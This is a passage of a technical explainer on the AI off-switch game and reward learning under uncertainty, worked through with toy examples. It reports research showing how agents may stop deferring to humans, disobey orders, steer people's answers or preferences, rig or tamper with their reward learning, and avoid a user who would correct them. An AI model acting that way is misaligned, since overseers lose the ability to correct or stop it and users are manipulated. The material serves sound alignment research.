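$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how noisy her decisions are. If $\beta$ is 10, she approves an action worth 30 about 95% of the time, one worth 10 about 73% of the time, and one worth nothing half the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her answers become random.

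Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. By the paper's Theorem 2, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, the rate at which her chance of approving rises with value. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, either by switching the robot off when $\mu$ is positive or by letting the action go ahead when $\mu$ is negative.

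This follows from the earlier split of the value of waiting into $\Pr(\text{approve})\,\mu$ plus the covariance between approval and value. For a normal belief, the covariance equals the variance times the average slope, which gives the first term. Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative, which is $\mu$ or zero, from $\Pr(\text{approve})\,\mu$ leaves the second term, $-|\mu|\Pr(C)$. The robot would lose this amount by waiting if she overruled it at random. The first term is what it gains because she tends to overrule it when she should.

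For example, let $\mu=10$, $\sigma=20$ and $\beta=10$. The average slope is about 0.014 and she switches the robot off about 35% of the time, so

$$\Delta\approx 400\times 0.01405-10\times 0.352\approx 5.6-3.5=2.1$$

The robot should wait, but its incentive is only about half of what it would be with a human who never errs. If the robot is more certain, the same human is no longer worth asking:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Incentive if she never errs | Incentive if $\beta=10$ |
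|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −1.3 |

In the bottom right case, the robot does better by going ahead without her. If $\mu$ were zero, the second term would vanish and the robot should wait however noisy her answers were, as long as they depended on $U$ at all.

For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)(1-\pi(U))]$. It is small if $\beta$ is large or if the human nearly always gives the same answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate a low incentive with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with the driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

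### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Beliefs are often not normally distributed, and people don't always err in this pattern. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) reduce the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those cases. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which lets them use standard game theory.

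Let $G$ be the probability that the action is good times its average value when good, and let $L$ be the probability that it is bad times its average loss when bad. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ in both cases, waiting is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G-\varepsilon L$ and acting is worth $G-L$. Waiting beats acting when

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{L+G}$$

Rob thinks the hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, so $L=8$ and $G=18$. He should ask her as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

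The five numbers are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, her chance of error doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A noisily rational human breaks this condition. In the example above where the incentive is 2.1, the five-number formula gives only about 0.4, because it gives her mistakes about trivial actions the same weight as mistakes about average ones.

In the garden, the error rate at which the machine should stop asking also depends on what it proposes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ whichever objective is right. Proposing to cut the trees is then worth $7.6-11.6\varepsilon$ and proposing to thin them $3.4-2.2\varepsilon$, while thinning them without asking is worth 3. A machine that proposes cutting should therefore ask as long as the owner's error rate is below about 40%. For a machine that can only propose thinning, the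 threshold is about 18%, because even a perfect answer would gain it only 0.4.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who errs isn't trying to minimize their own utility. In their model, the human first tells the robot which options she prefers, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses her answers to form a belief about her utility function, then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one, or let her choose. Her judgment of each recipe includes some random noise.

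They prove that if her judgment is noisy and the robot has no uncertainty about her utility function, letting her choose is never optimal. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a human who errs, though the table above shows that it isn't sufficient. Their noise also makes the incentive easier to calculate. If the robot's belief about the difference in value between the recipes has mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise in each of her judgments has variance $\sigma^2$, their expected payoffs give

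$$\Delta=\frac{\tau^2}{S}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{S}\right)-|m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{S}\right),\qquad S=\sqrt{\tau^2+2\sigma^2}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With $m=10$, $\tau=20$ and $\sigma=12$, the incentive is again about 2.1, and anyone with a table of the normal distribution can check it.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred, while robots that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes did. Which of three methods they used to calculate the distribution made little difference. The theorem already implies that the first robot never defers, so the simulations are more useful for comparing the methods. A designer can apparently use an approximation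 to the posterior that takes less computation without changing the robot's decisions much.

### Listening and deferring

A small error rate is enough to remove the incentive if the agent is already confident. In Neth's version of the hotel example, where the booking's value to Alice ranges from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40. If her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, letting her decide is worth

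$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

This is less than 40 if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%. Rob should then book the hotel without giving Alice a chance to stop him.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, even though Rob maximizes expected value and Alice's answer is free. The theorem covers listening, where an agent hears the answer and then chooses for itself, but not deferring, where it has to abide by the answer, because the proof relies on the agent being able to ignore what it learns. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, Rob should book regardless of Alice's answer, as before, so listening is worth 40. Deferring is worth 39.68, because he would have to cancel after every "no". Only about 16% of those answers would be mistakes, but a mistaken "no" loses 45 on average, while a correct one saves only 5.

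The same difference appears in the garden. If the owner's answers are right 80% of the time, a machine that listens gets 5.32, as it did with the neighbor's hint, and a machine that proposes cutting and defers gets 5.28. The gap comes entirely from what happens after the owner refuses, when the machine that listens thins the trees and the one that defers has to leave them alone. If the answers are right only 55% of the time, listening gets 3 and deferring gets about 2.4.

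Rob's incentive to listen gives Alice little control over him. He will listen to her and then book the hotel anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

Neth's 1.2% threshold assumes that Alice is as likely to err about a hotel worth 90 to her as about one worth 1. If she is wrong 2% of the time overall but is noisily rational, nearly all her mistakes concern hotels she hardly cares about. Her mistakes then lower the value of deferring by about 0.03 instead of 0.82, so Rob should still defer. But Neth's reasons for expecting misleading answers include lying and self-deception as well as poor reception, and people also lie about important matters. He also points out that for any fixed error rate above zero, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough that booking is right.

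A designer could try to restore deference by making Rob believe that Alice never errs. Neth replies that an assistant with such a poor model of people would be bad at much of its work. It would also draw the wrong conclusions whenever Alice approved something by mistake.

### Whether an agent should obey an erring human

One reply to Neth is that Rob is right not to defer. If Alice would love the hotel and says "no" by mistake, she is better off with an assistant that books it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument more generally. In its model, a human who knows the objective gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot can obey or disobey. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses each order as evidence to update its probabilities over possible objectives, then acts on the resulting average objective.

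The second robot never does worse on average, provided its model is correct. It can always obey, so it disobeys only when something else has a higher expected value. They also prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, her latest order is best under every objective the robot still considers possible, so it is also best under their average. If she does err, a robot that keeps learning will eventually recognize some of her mistakes.

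In their simulations, the robot's advantage over an obedient one grew as it learned, and it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were right. The robot eventually gained more when the human was less rational, because it had more mistakes to correct. But it took longer to reach that larger gain, because her orders were also worse evidence about what she wanted.

This robot learns from what the human says instead of deferring to her, so its advantage is closely related to Good's theorem. Milli and colleagues warn that the advantage can turn into "rebellion regret" if the robot's model of the human or of her possible objectives is wrong.

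Neth accepts that disobeying can be rational from Rob's point of view, and that it looks fine to us if Rob's prior is reasonable. But he objects that deference was supposed to make a good prior unnecessary. Writing a reward function that captures what people want is very hard, and the off-switch game seemed to offer a way around this, because a robot with a flawed idea of the objective would still let people stop it. If people can err, though, whether Rob lets Alice stop him depends on his prior, and specifying the right prior is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function.

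Suppose Alice is wrong 10% of the time. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to her, deferring to her is worth 15.4 and booking is worth 10, so he defers. If he thinks it is worth between −10 and 90, deferring is worth 36.4 and booking is worth 40, so he books. Alice would give the same answers in both cases, but in the second she has no chance to stop him.

Neth is right that uncertainty alone guarantees nothing here, but the designer only needs a prior that puts the threshold $L/(L+G)$ comfortably above the human's error rate, not an exact one. This is easier for an action that could be very bad than for a hotel booking, because a larger possible loss raises $L$. A plan that might permanently turn the sky orange, an example Neth borrows from Russell, should have a high threshold under any sensible prior, though a prior that gives almost no probability to people minding would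 be dangerous.

Milli and colleagues offer a partial alternative, a robot that acts on the objective that best explains the orders so far, without weighing it by a prior. They prove that this robot follows the human's first order whenever some candidate objective would make that order the best choice, provided the size of its estimates is suitably limited. A robot that acts on the average objective may disobey even the first order if its prior strongly favors a different action. The designer can therefore get some early obedience by giving up some expected value. The robot without a prior also obeys less as orders accumulate, so the protection applies mostly while it knows least.

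### When asking is costly

The off-switch game also assumes that asking the human takes no time or effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop this assumption in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. A person has to listen to each proposal and think about it while the robot waits. They imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

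If a question costs $c$, the robot should ask only when the incentive to wait is larger than $c$. For an action it would otherwise take, and a human who errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the condition is

$$(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon G>c$$

With Russell's numbers, Rob should ask Alice if the question costs less than 8 when she makes no errors, or less than 5.4 when she is wrong 10% of the time. With Neth's numbers and no errors, he should ask only if it costs less than 0.5. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing from the human's answer, so any cost will stop it from asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for their model, even when the human is perfectly rational. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalize the robot for communicating.

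Skipping a question is a milder failure than disabling a switch. Freedman and Gleave note that a robot that acts without asking may still shut down when told to. In the basic game, acting without asking is the same choice as disabling the switch, because Alice can't intervene unless Rob waits for her. In practice, a designer can often leave the switch working and let the robot ask only about the actions for which the inequality holds. A working switch has no downside until someone uses it, but when the robot doesn't ask, people have to notice the problem themselves.

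Reducing the human's errors can raise the cost of asking. People are worse at judging a long, complicated plan than a single step, so a robot that submits whole plans for approval has more reason to distrust the answers. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking about small steps instead, but the number of questions then grows with the length of the plan. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps and each question costs 0.5, asking about all of them costs 10, more than the 8 that a perfect answer about the whole booking is worth to Rob. Small steps may also be hard to judge. One reader of their post gave the example of approving individual bits that an AI sends over the internet.

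The original game has only one round, and repeating it creates a different problem. Suppose a robot can make 100 proposals, and the human rejects the first by telling it to shut down. The robot learns that the first action was bad, but it might still find a good one among its other options, so it prefers to stay on and propose something else. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the action but stay on. If she tells it to shut down when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer, so it no longer has a reason to resist. This solution relies on her using the two answers correctly.

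### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

An agent may have good reason not to ask even if the human is perfectly rational and answers are free. Garber and colleagues show this with an example in which an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code works properly on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has these values:

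| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is 1.

The best joint policy is for the assistant to run the older code immediately and ask only about the newer code. Running the older code is worth 1 on average, since it helps on version 1.0 and does little harm on version 2.0. When the assistant asks about the newer code, the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The two kinds of code are equally likely, so the average payoff is 7/4. Always asking loses value because she would refuse the older code on version 1.0, where it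 would have worked.

The human makes no mistakes here, given what she knows. Her answer depends on her own computer but not on the code, so it isn't a reliable guide to whether this action is good. The original off-switch game leaves out this situation because the human there knows everything the assistant knows.

Garber and colleagues call an agent's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the other player's observations reveal. They prove that if the assistant's observations are redundant, some optimal joint policy has it always ask. If the human's observations are redundant, some optimal joint policy has the assistant never ask. The better informed player can safely make the decision, even if neither player knows everything. Neither result applies to the file example, because each player knows something that the other doesn't.

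A simple remedy is for the assistant to say what it knows. If it can tell the human which version the code is for, she can approve exactly the two combinations with positive values, for a payoff of 2. The assistant can then always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant with enough possible messages to report everything it has observed can always defer without losing any value. A designer who wants an agent to defer should therefore consider what its requests for approval contain, as well as how often it makes them.

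### Why better information can reduce deference

Partial remedies are less dependable. Garber and colleagues show with an example that an assistant does not always ask more often when the human is better informed. The human's computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
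| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the assistant should ask about type B but run type A without asking, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

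The assistant asks less because her extra knowledge changes her answers for both types of code but improves them only for type B. On version 1.1, she doesn't know which type the assistant has. If it always asked, she would approve, because the average of −2 and 3 is positive. Approving is right for type B but wrong for type A. Asking about type A code would then be worth 1/3 on average, less than the 2/3 for running it unasked. When she could see only the first digit, asking about type A was worth 1.

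Always asking would give 7/6 with the better informed human, up from 1. So the extra information helps even if the designer requires the assistant to always ask, but it also gives the assistant a new reason not to ask. Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant may ask less often when it is less informed, or when it can send more messages but still can't convey everything it knows.

More information never lowers the payoff of the best joint policy, as long as the human takes account of why the assistant is asking. If she ignores the fact that it chose to ask, telling her more can make both of them worse off.

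The assistant skips a question only when doing so raises the payoff it shares with the human. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. The policy that maximizes the payoff may then not be the one she wants, and she may have good reason to prefer an assistant that asks.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines private knowledge with a cost of asking. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall. The supervisor can't see this from the floor and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, for an average of 49, so she would let it go ahead even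 if the robot asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

If she understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would know from being asked that she should stop the grab. Asking would then be worthwhile if the robot thought there was more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that she was the kind of supervisor who would want it stopped. In the example, the robot thinks this chance is 50%. The expected gain over never asking is then 96, averaged over all cases, including the 70% in which the shelf is sound and there is nothing to report.

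The robot in this model can only go ahead or ask. A robot that could cancel the grab itself might avoid the accident without its supervisor's help. But when a robot has to rely on its supervisor, being uncertain about what she wants makes asking worthwhile only if she knows what it means when the robot asks. Tong finds that she can learn this over repeated rounds, either by watching how the robot's actions turn out or by noticing when it asks.

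## Agents that can influence what they learn about the objective

An agent that can influence the answers it gets may steer people toward the convenient answer instead of the true one. Its uncertainty can then make it behave worse than an agent that is certain of the average objective.

Suppose the designer programs the gardening machine to treat whatever the owner says as the right objective. As before, the owner wants timber with probability 0.6 and the trees kept with probability 0.4. The owner answers a neutral question truthfully, but always answers "timber" to a leading question about next winter's firewood, even if they want the trees kept.

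| What the machine does | Value by its own score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Thins without asking | 3 | 3 |
| Asks the neutral question and obeys | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Asks the leading question and obeys | 10 | 2 |

The machine asks the leading question because the answer "timber" lets it score 10, while "kept" lets it score only 4. It then cuts the trees even for owners who wanted them kept, and does worse for owners on average than if it had thinned the trees without asking.

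### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as any rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$ for every complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent picks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

This has the same form as Dewey's rule for value learners. It does not restrict $P(R\mid h)$, so a learning process can set the objective to whatever the owner says or to whatever the machine writes on the shed wall.

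A learning process is **unriggable** if no policy changes the expected result of learning. That is, the average reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. The garden process is riggable. With the neutral question, the average is 0.6 of the "timber" function plus 0.4 of the "kept" function, and with the leading question it is all "timber".

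A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if learning only uncovers facts about the environment $\mu$, meaning the way the world would respond to anything the agent might do:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's posterior over environments averages to its prior under any policy, so the average reward function is $\sum_\mu P(\mu)\sum_R P(R\mid\mu)\,R$, which doesn't depend on $\pi$.

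An unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable. But if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behavior. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. With the counterpart, however, the agent may be learning about objectives that nobody had in mind.

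An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and its objective is normally for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its objective so that it will want its side to lose. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still reverse its objective, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), likens an unriggable process to a treatment that has no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment that has no effect on any individual.

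### Choosing which parent to ask

The main example in *Pitfalls* is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A simulated agent moves around a small grid, with money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. The first parent the agent asks determines which reward function is right. If the agent asks neither parent, each reward function keeps a probability of one half.

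The agent's behavior depends on what it expects the parents to say. The true scores in this table are based on the mother's answer, which Armstrong and colleagues also take to be correct.

| What the parents would say | Learning process | What the agent does | Its own score | True score | Best true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, either equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
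| Independent answers, each equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first two rows, the agent asks the father because he is closer. Going to him and then to the right square takes three turns, for a score of 9.7 or 0.7. In the second row, he disagrees with the mother half the time, and when he does, the agent's true score is −0.3. Under the equivalent uninfluenceable process for this row, if both parents would say "banker", the right objective is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which penalizes picking up the stethoscope.

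In the third row, the agent already knows what each parent will say. It asks the mother because her answer lets it count the money in full, while the father's would leave it with 0.7. In the last row, asking either parent would commit the agent to the stethoscope, so it asks neither, keeps its probabilities at one half, and counts the money as worth 5.

### Choosing something worse under every objective

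In the third row, walking straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker function and −0.1 under the doctor function, while visiting the mother first scores 9.5 and −0.5. The detour is worse under both functions, but the agent takes it because the visit changes which of the two scores counts.

A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more disturbing example. An agent can give someone heroin or ask first. If it asks, the person says no, and the agent adopts an objective that gives 1 for asking and −1 for giving the heroin. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and adopts an objective that gives 7 for asking and 5 for giving the heroin. Asking scores 2 points more under both objectives, but the agent gives the heroin without asking because it then scores 5 instead of 1.

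Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. They also prove that, for any riggable process, replacing the reward functions while keeping the learning rule the same can lead the agent to choose such a policy. An agent with a riggable process won't necessarily do this with its original reward functions.

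### Why a fixed prior over a fixed fact is safe

A Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem if $\theta$, the right objective, is a fact that its actions can't change. For any action $a$, its expected posterior is

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,P(\theta\mid o,a)=\sum_o P(\theta,o\mid a)=P(\theta)$$

The last step holds because $a$ doesn't affect $\theta$. In the garden, after the neutral question, the probability of "timber" becomes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. After the leading question it stays at 0.6, because a machine that understands the question knows that every owner will say "timber". The average is 0.6 in both cases. After the leading question, the machine would have to thin the trees, for a value of 3, so it asks the neutral question and gets 7.6. Its only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative.

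Such an agent would also not choose a policy that is worse than another under every candidate objective, because its probabilities for the objectives don't depend on which policy it is evaluating.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls the requirement that actions can't shift expected values "conservation of expected ethics". He points out that it has to hold given any fact, not just overall. The chess agent violates this stronger version because, given that the coin will land heads, the agent's choice determines its objective.

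He also warns of a simple design mistake, in which the agent evaluates its future actions using its present probabilities. In the garden, such a machine would value cutting after "timber" at only 2 and leaving the trees after "kept" at only 1.6. It would then value asking at 1.84, less than the 3 for thinning, so it would thin the trees instead of asking, even though the answer would be free and perfectly reliable.

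### Where the protection ends

Some learning procedures look Bayesian even though the agent can change what it is predicting. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of predicting which face a coin on a rock will show in two hours, when you can visit it in one. You could start at 50% and update on what you see, but you could also turn the coin over. An agent can similarly influence what its owner will say tonight, though it can't change what its owner wanted last week.

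The agent also needs a correct model of its evidence, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the designer has to specify that model. If the machine wrongly believes that owners answer leading questions truthfully, it has no reason to prefer the neutral question. If the leading question is slightly quicker, the machine will ask it, cut every owner's trees and deliver a value of 2.

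Some ways of influencing people's answers are useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested questions worded to make people's choices better fit the model used to learn from those choices. One wording led to near-optimal behavior more often than the control wording, but another didn't help consistently.

Even an uninfluenceable agent can treat people badly, for example by interrogating someone by force to learn their preferences faster. Koen Holtman, commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, gives the example of an agent that is certain its objective is to make its teacher smile. Nothing can change that objective, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

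### Ways to stop the agent from steering its learning

The counterfactual method turns any learning process into one the agent cannot influence. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent adopts the objective it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, and the counterfactual agent achieved the best true score in every row. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the function itself. If it is instead told to maximize the function people would have written had they never turned it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

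*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) says this method isn't suitable if people are to control the agent in the actual world. The agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy, and it has to predict events that never happened. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so avoiding rigging means deciding a lot in advance.

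Another approach is to have the agent score its plans by its current objective, even if people may change that objective later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that is mistakenly rewarded for collecting rocks, and a user who will change the reward to diamonds if the two meet. An agent that takes this change into account when planning avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that plans as though its objective will never change doesn't avoid the user and collects diamonds once corrected.

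The second agent accepts corrections but doesn't prepare for them. If the owner will phone overnight and the agent can't undo its work, it will still thin the trees on the first day, for a two-day total of 6, even though leaving them alone that day would give a total of 9.2. The paper suggests a combination in which the agent learns about its objective as a Bayesian would, but plans as though nobody will ever alter its learning process. The agent can then prepare for new information, and people can still replace the learning process if that process goes wrong.

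Armstrong proposes compensating the agent whenever its objective changes, so that it expects to neither gain nor lose. It then has no reason to prevent or seek the change. But it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

### When the owner's preferences can change

The machine might also change what the owner wants. Suppose it could make every owner sincerely want timber by sending them photographs of applewood furniture for a month. Sending the photographs and then cutting is worth 10 by the preferences owners end up with, but 2 by the preferences they began with. Asking and obeying is worth 7.6. The leading question gave the same numbers, but this time the owner's answer is true, so better evidence wouldn't solve the problem.

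Behavior can change even when preferences stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer a fixed reward function from someone who is still learning to pursue it. But if the preferences themselves change, the designer has to decide which ones count.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses an MDP in which the agent's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step, converting him is worthwhile over three or more steps.

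Counting only a person's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent this. If Bob is already a believer, the system will keep him a believer. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The system will push him into that life and keep him in it, because his original self wanted it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences count | What the choice gives up or gets wrong |
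|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock preferences in or leave the person unhappy |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on those preferences, and can still influence them |
| The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
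| The person's, looking one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Relies on the designer's judgment, and can still push the person away from that set |
| Every set they could come to have, none of which may fare worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They assume that the AI already knows every preference the person could have and how its actions would change those preferences, so removing the uncertainty wouldn't settle which choice is right.

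If the garden's owner could come to want either timber or the trees kept, the last rule would make the machine leave the trees alone. To an owner who wants the trees kept, thinning is worth 3 and leaving them alone is worth 4, so the rule excludes thinning even though it is worth 1.4 more than leaving them alone on average. When the rule allows no useful action, Carroll and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all.

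## Decision rules that do not average

Suppose the gardening machine again has nothing to observe and nobody to ask, and it gives "timber" a probability of 0.8. The expected values are 6 for cutting, 3 for thinning and 0.8 for leaving the trees alone, so a machine that maximizes expected value cuts. A machine that scores each action by its worst result under any candidate objective gives cutting −10, thinning 3 and leaving the trees alone 0, so it thins.

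Uncertainty changes what the second machine does even though it can learn nothing, because the averaging result covers only agents that maximize expected value.

A designer can also mix the two rules, giving the average a weight of $w$ and the worst case a weight of $1-w$. Cutting then scores $6w-10(1-w)=16w-10$. Thinning scores 3 whatever the weight, so the machine switches from thinning to cutting when $w$ passes 13/16. If the probability of "timber" is $p$, the switch comes at $w=13/(20p)$, which is never below 0.65. A machine that gives the average a weight of 0.6 will therefore never cut while "kept" is on its list, even if the probability of "kept" is one in a million.

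### Regret and the worst share of cases

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one under the same candidate, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Action | Regret if "timber" | Regret if "kept" | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Thin | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The machine thins. If it can randomize, it does better by cutting with probability 0.3 and thinning otherwise, which gives an expected regret of 4.9 under both candidates. An agent that maximizes expected value never gains by randomizing like this.

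Minimizing regret has an advantage over maximizing the worst case when some candidate objective rates every action equally badly. If a few owners would be furious whatever the machine did, and so would score every action at −20, then every action has a worst case of −20 and the worst-case rule can't choose between them. Regret under that candidate is zero for every action, so the candidate doesn't affect the choice, and a machine that minimizes regret still thins.

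*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies regret to a related problem. A simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner scores almost perfectly in training but fails when the cheese moves. Ordinary training on random mazes produced this mistake until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that select the mazes with the highest regret avoided it when only 1% did. But in a harder task with keys and chests, one of these methods estimated regret badly and did worse than ordinary training. The uncertainty is about the maze, and the trainer knows the true reward. An agent unsure of its objective can't use the method directly, because it doesn't know which reward to measure regret against.

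A third rule, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages over the worst share of cases. For a value $X$ that depends on which candidate is right, and a worst share of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\sigma-X,0)\right]\right)$$

In the garden, the worst half of cases for cutting is made up of "kept", with probability 0.2, and "timber", with the remaining 0.3. Cutting scores (0.2 × −10 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 2, so the machine thins. It would cut if it averaged over more than the worst 57% of cases. Unlike the worst-case rule, CVaR depends on the probabilities. Even a machine that averages over only the worst 5% of cases will cut once the probability of "timber" is above 98.25%.

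### What the rules need from the designer

The worst-case and regret rules need no probabilities, so they appeal to a designer who can't defend a prior. But their choices depend more on which candidates the designer lists. Suppose the designer adds an owner who is dangerously allergic to sawdust, with a probability of 0.001 and a value of −20 for both cutting and thinning. The averages move by less than 0.03, and a machine that averages over the worst half still thins, but machines that use the worst case or regret now leave the trees alone.

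These rules also need the candidates' values to be comparable, sometimes more so than averaging does. Adding 20 to every "kept" value doesn't change which action has the best average or the least regret. But the worst case for cutting rises to 10 while the worst case for thinning stays at 3, so the worst-case machine cuts. For the worst-case rule, the designer therefore has to fix a common zero point as well as a common unit. Regret needs only the common unit, but changing the relative scale can change the choice. If we multiply the "kept" values by less than 0.5, the regret machine cuts, and if we multiply them by more than 10, it leaves the trees.

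| Rule | Choice at $p=0.8$ | Uses probabilities | Can adding a constant to one candidate matter? | Can multiplying one candidate matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Cut | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst case | Thin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Thin | No | No | Yes |
| Average of the worst half | Thin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variance voting | Cut | Yes | No | No |
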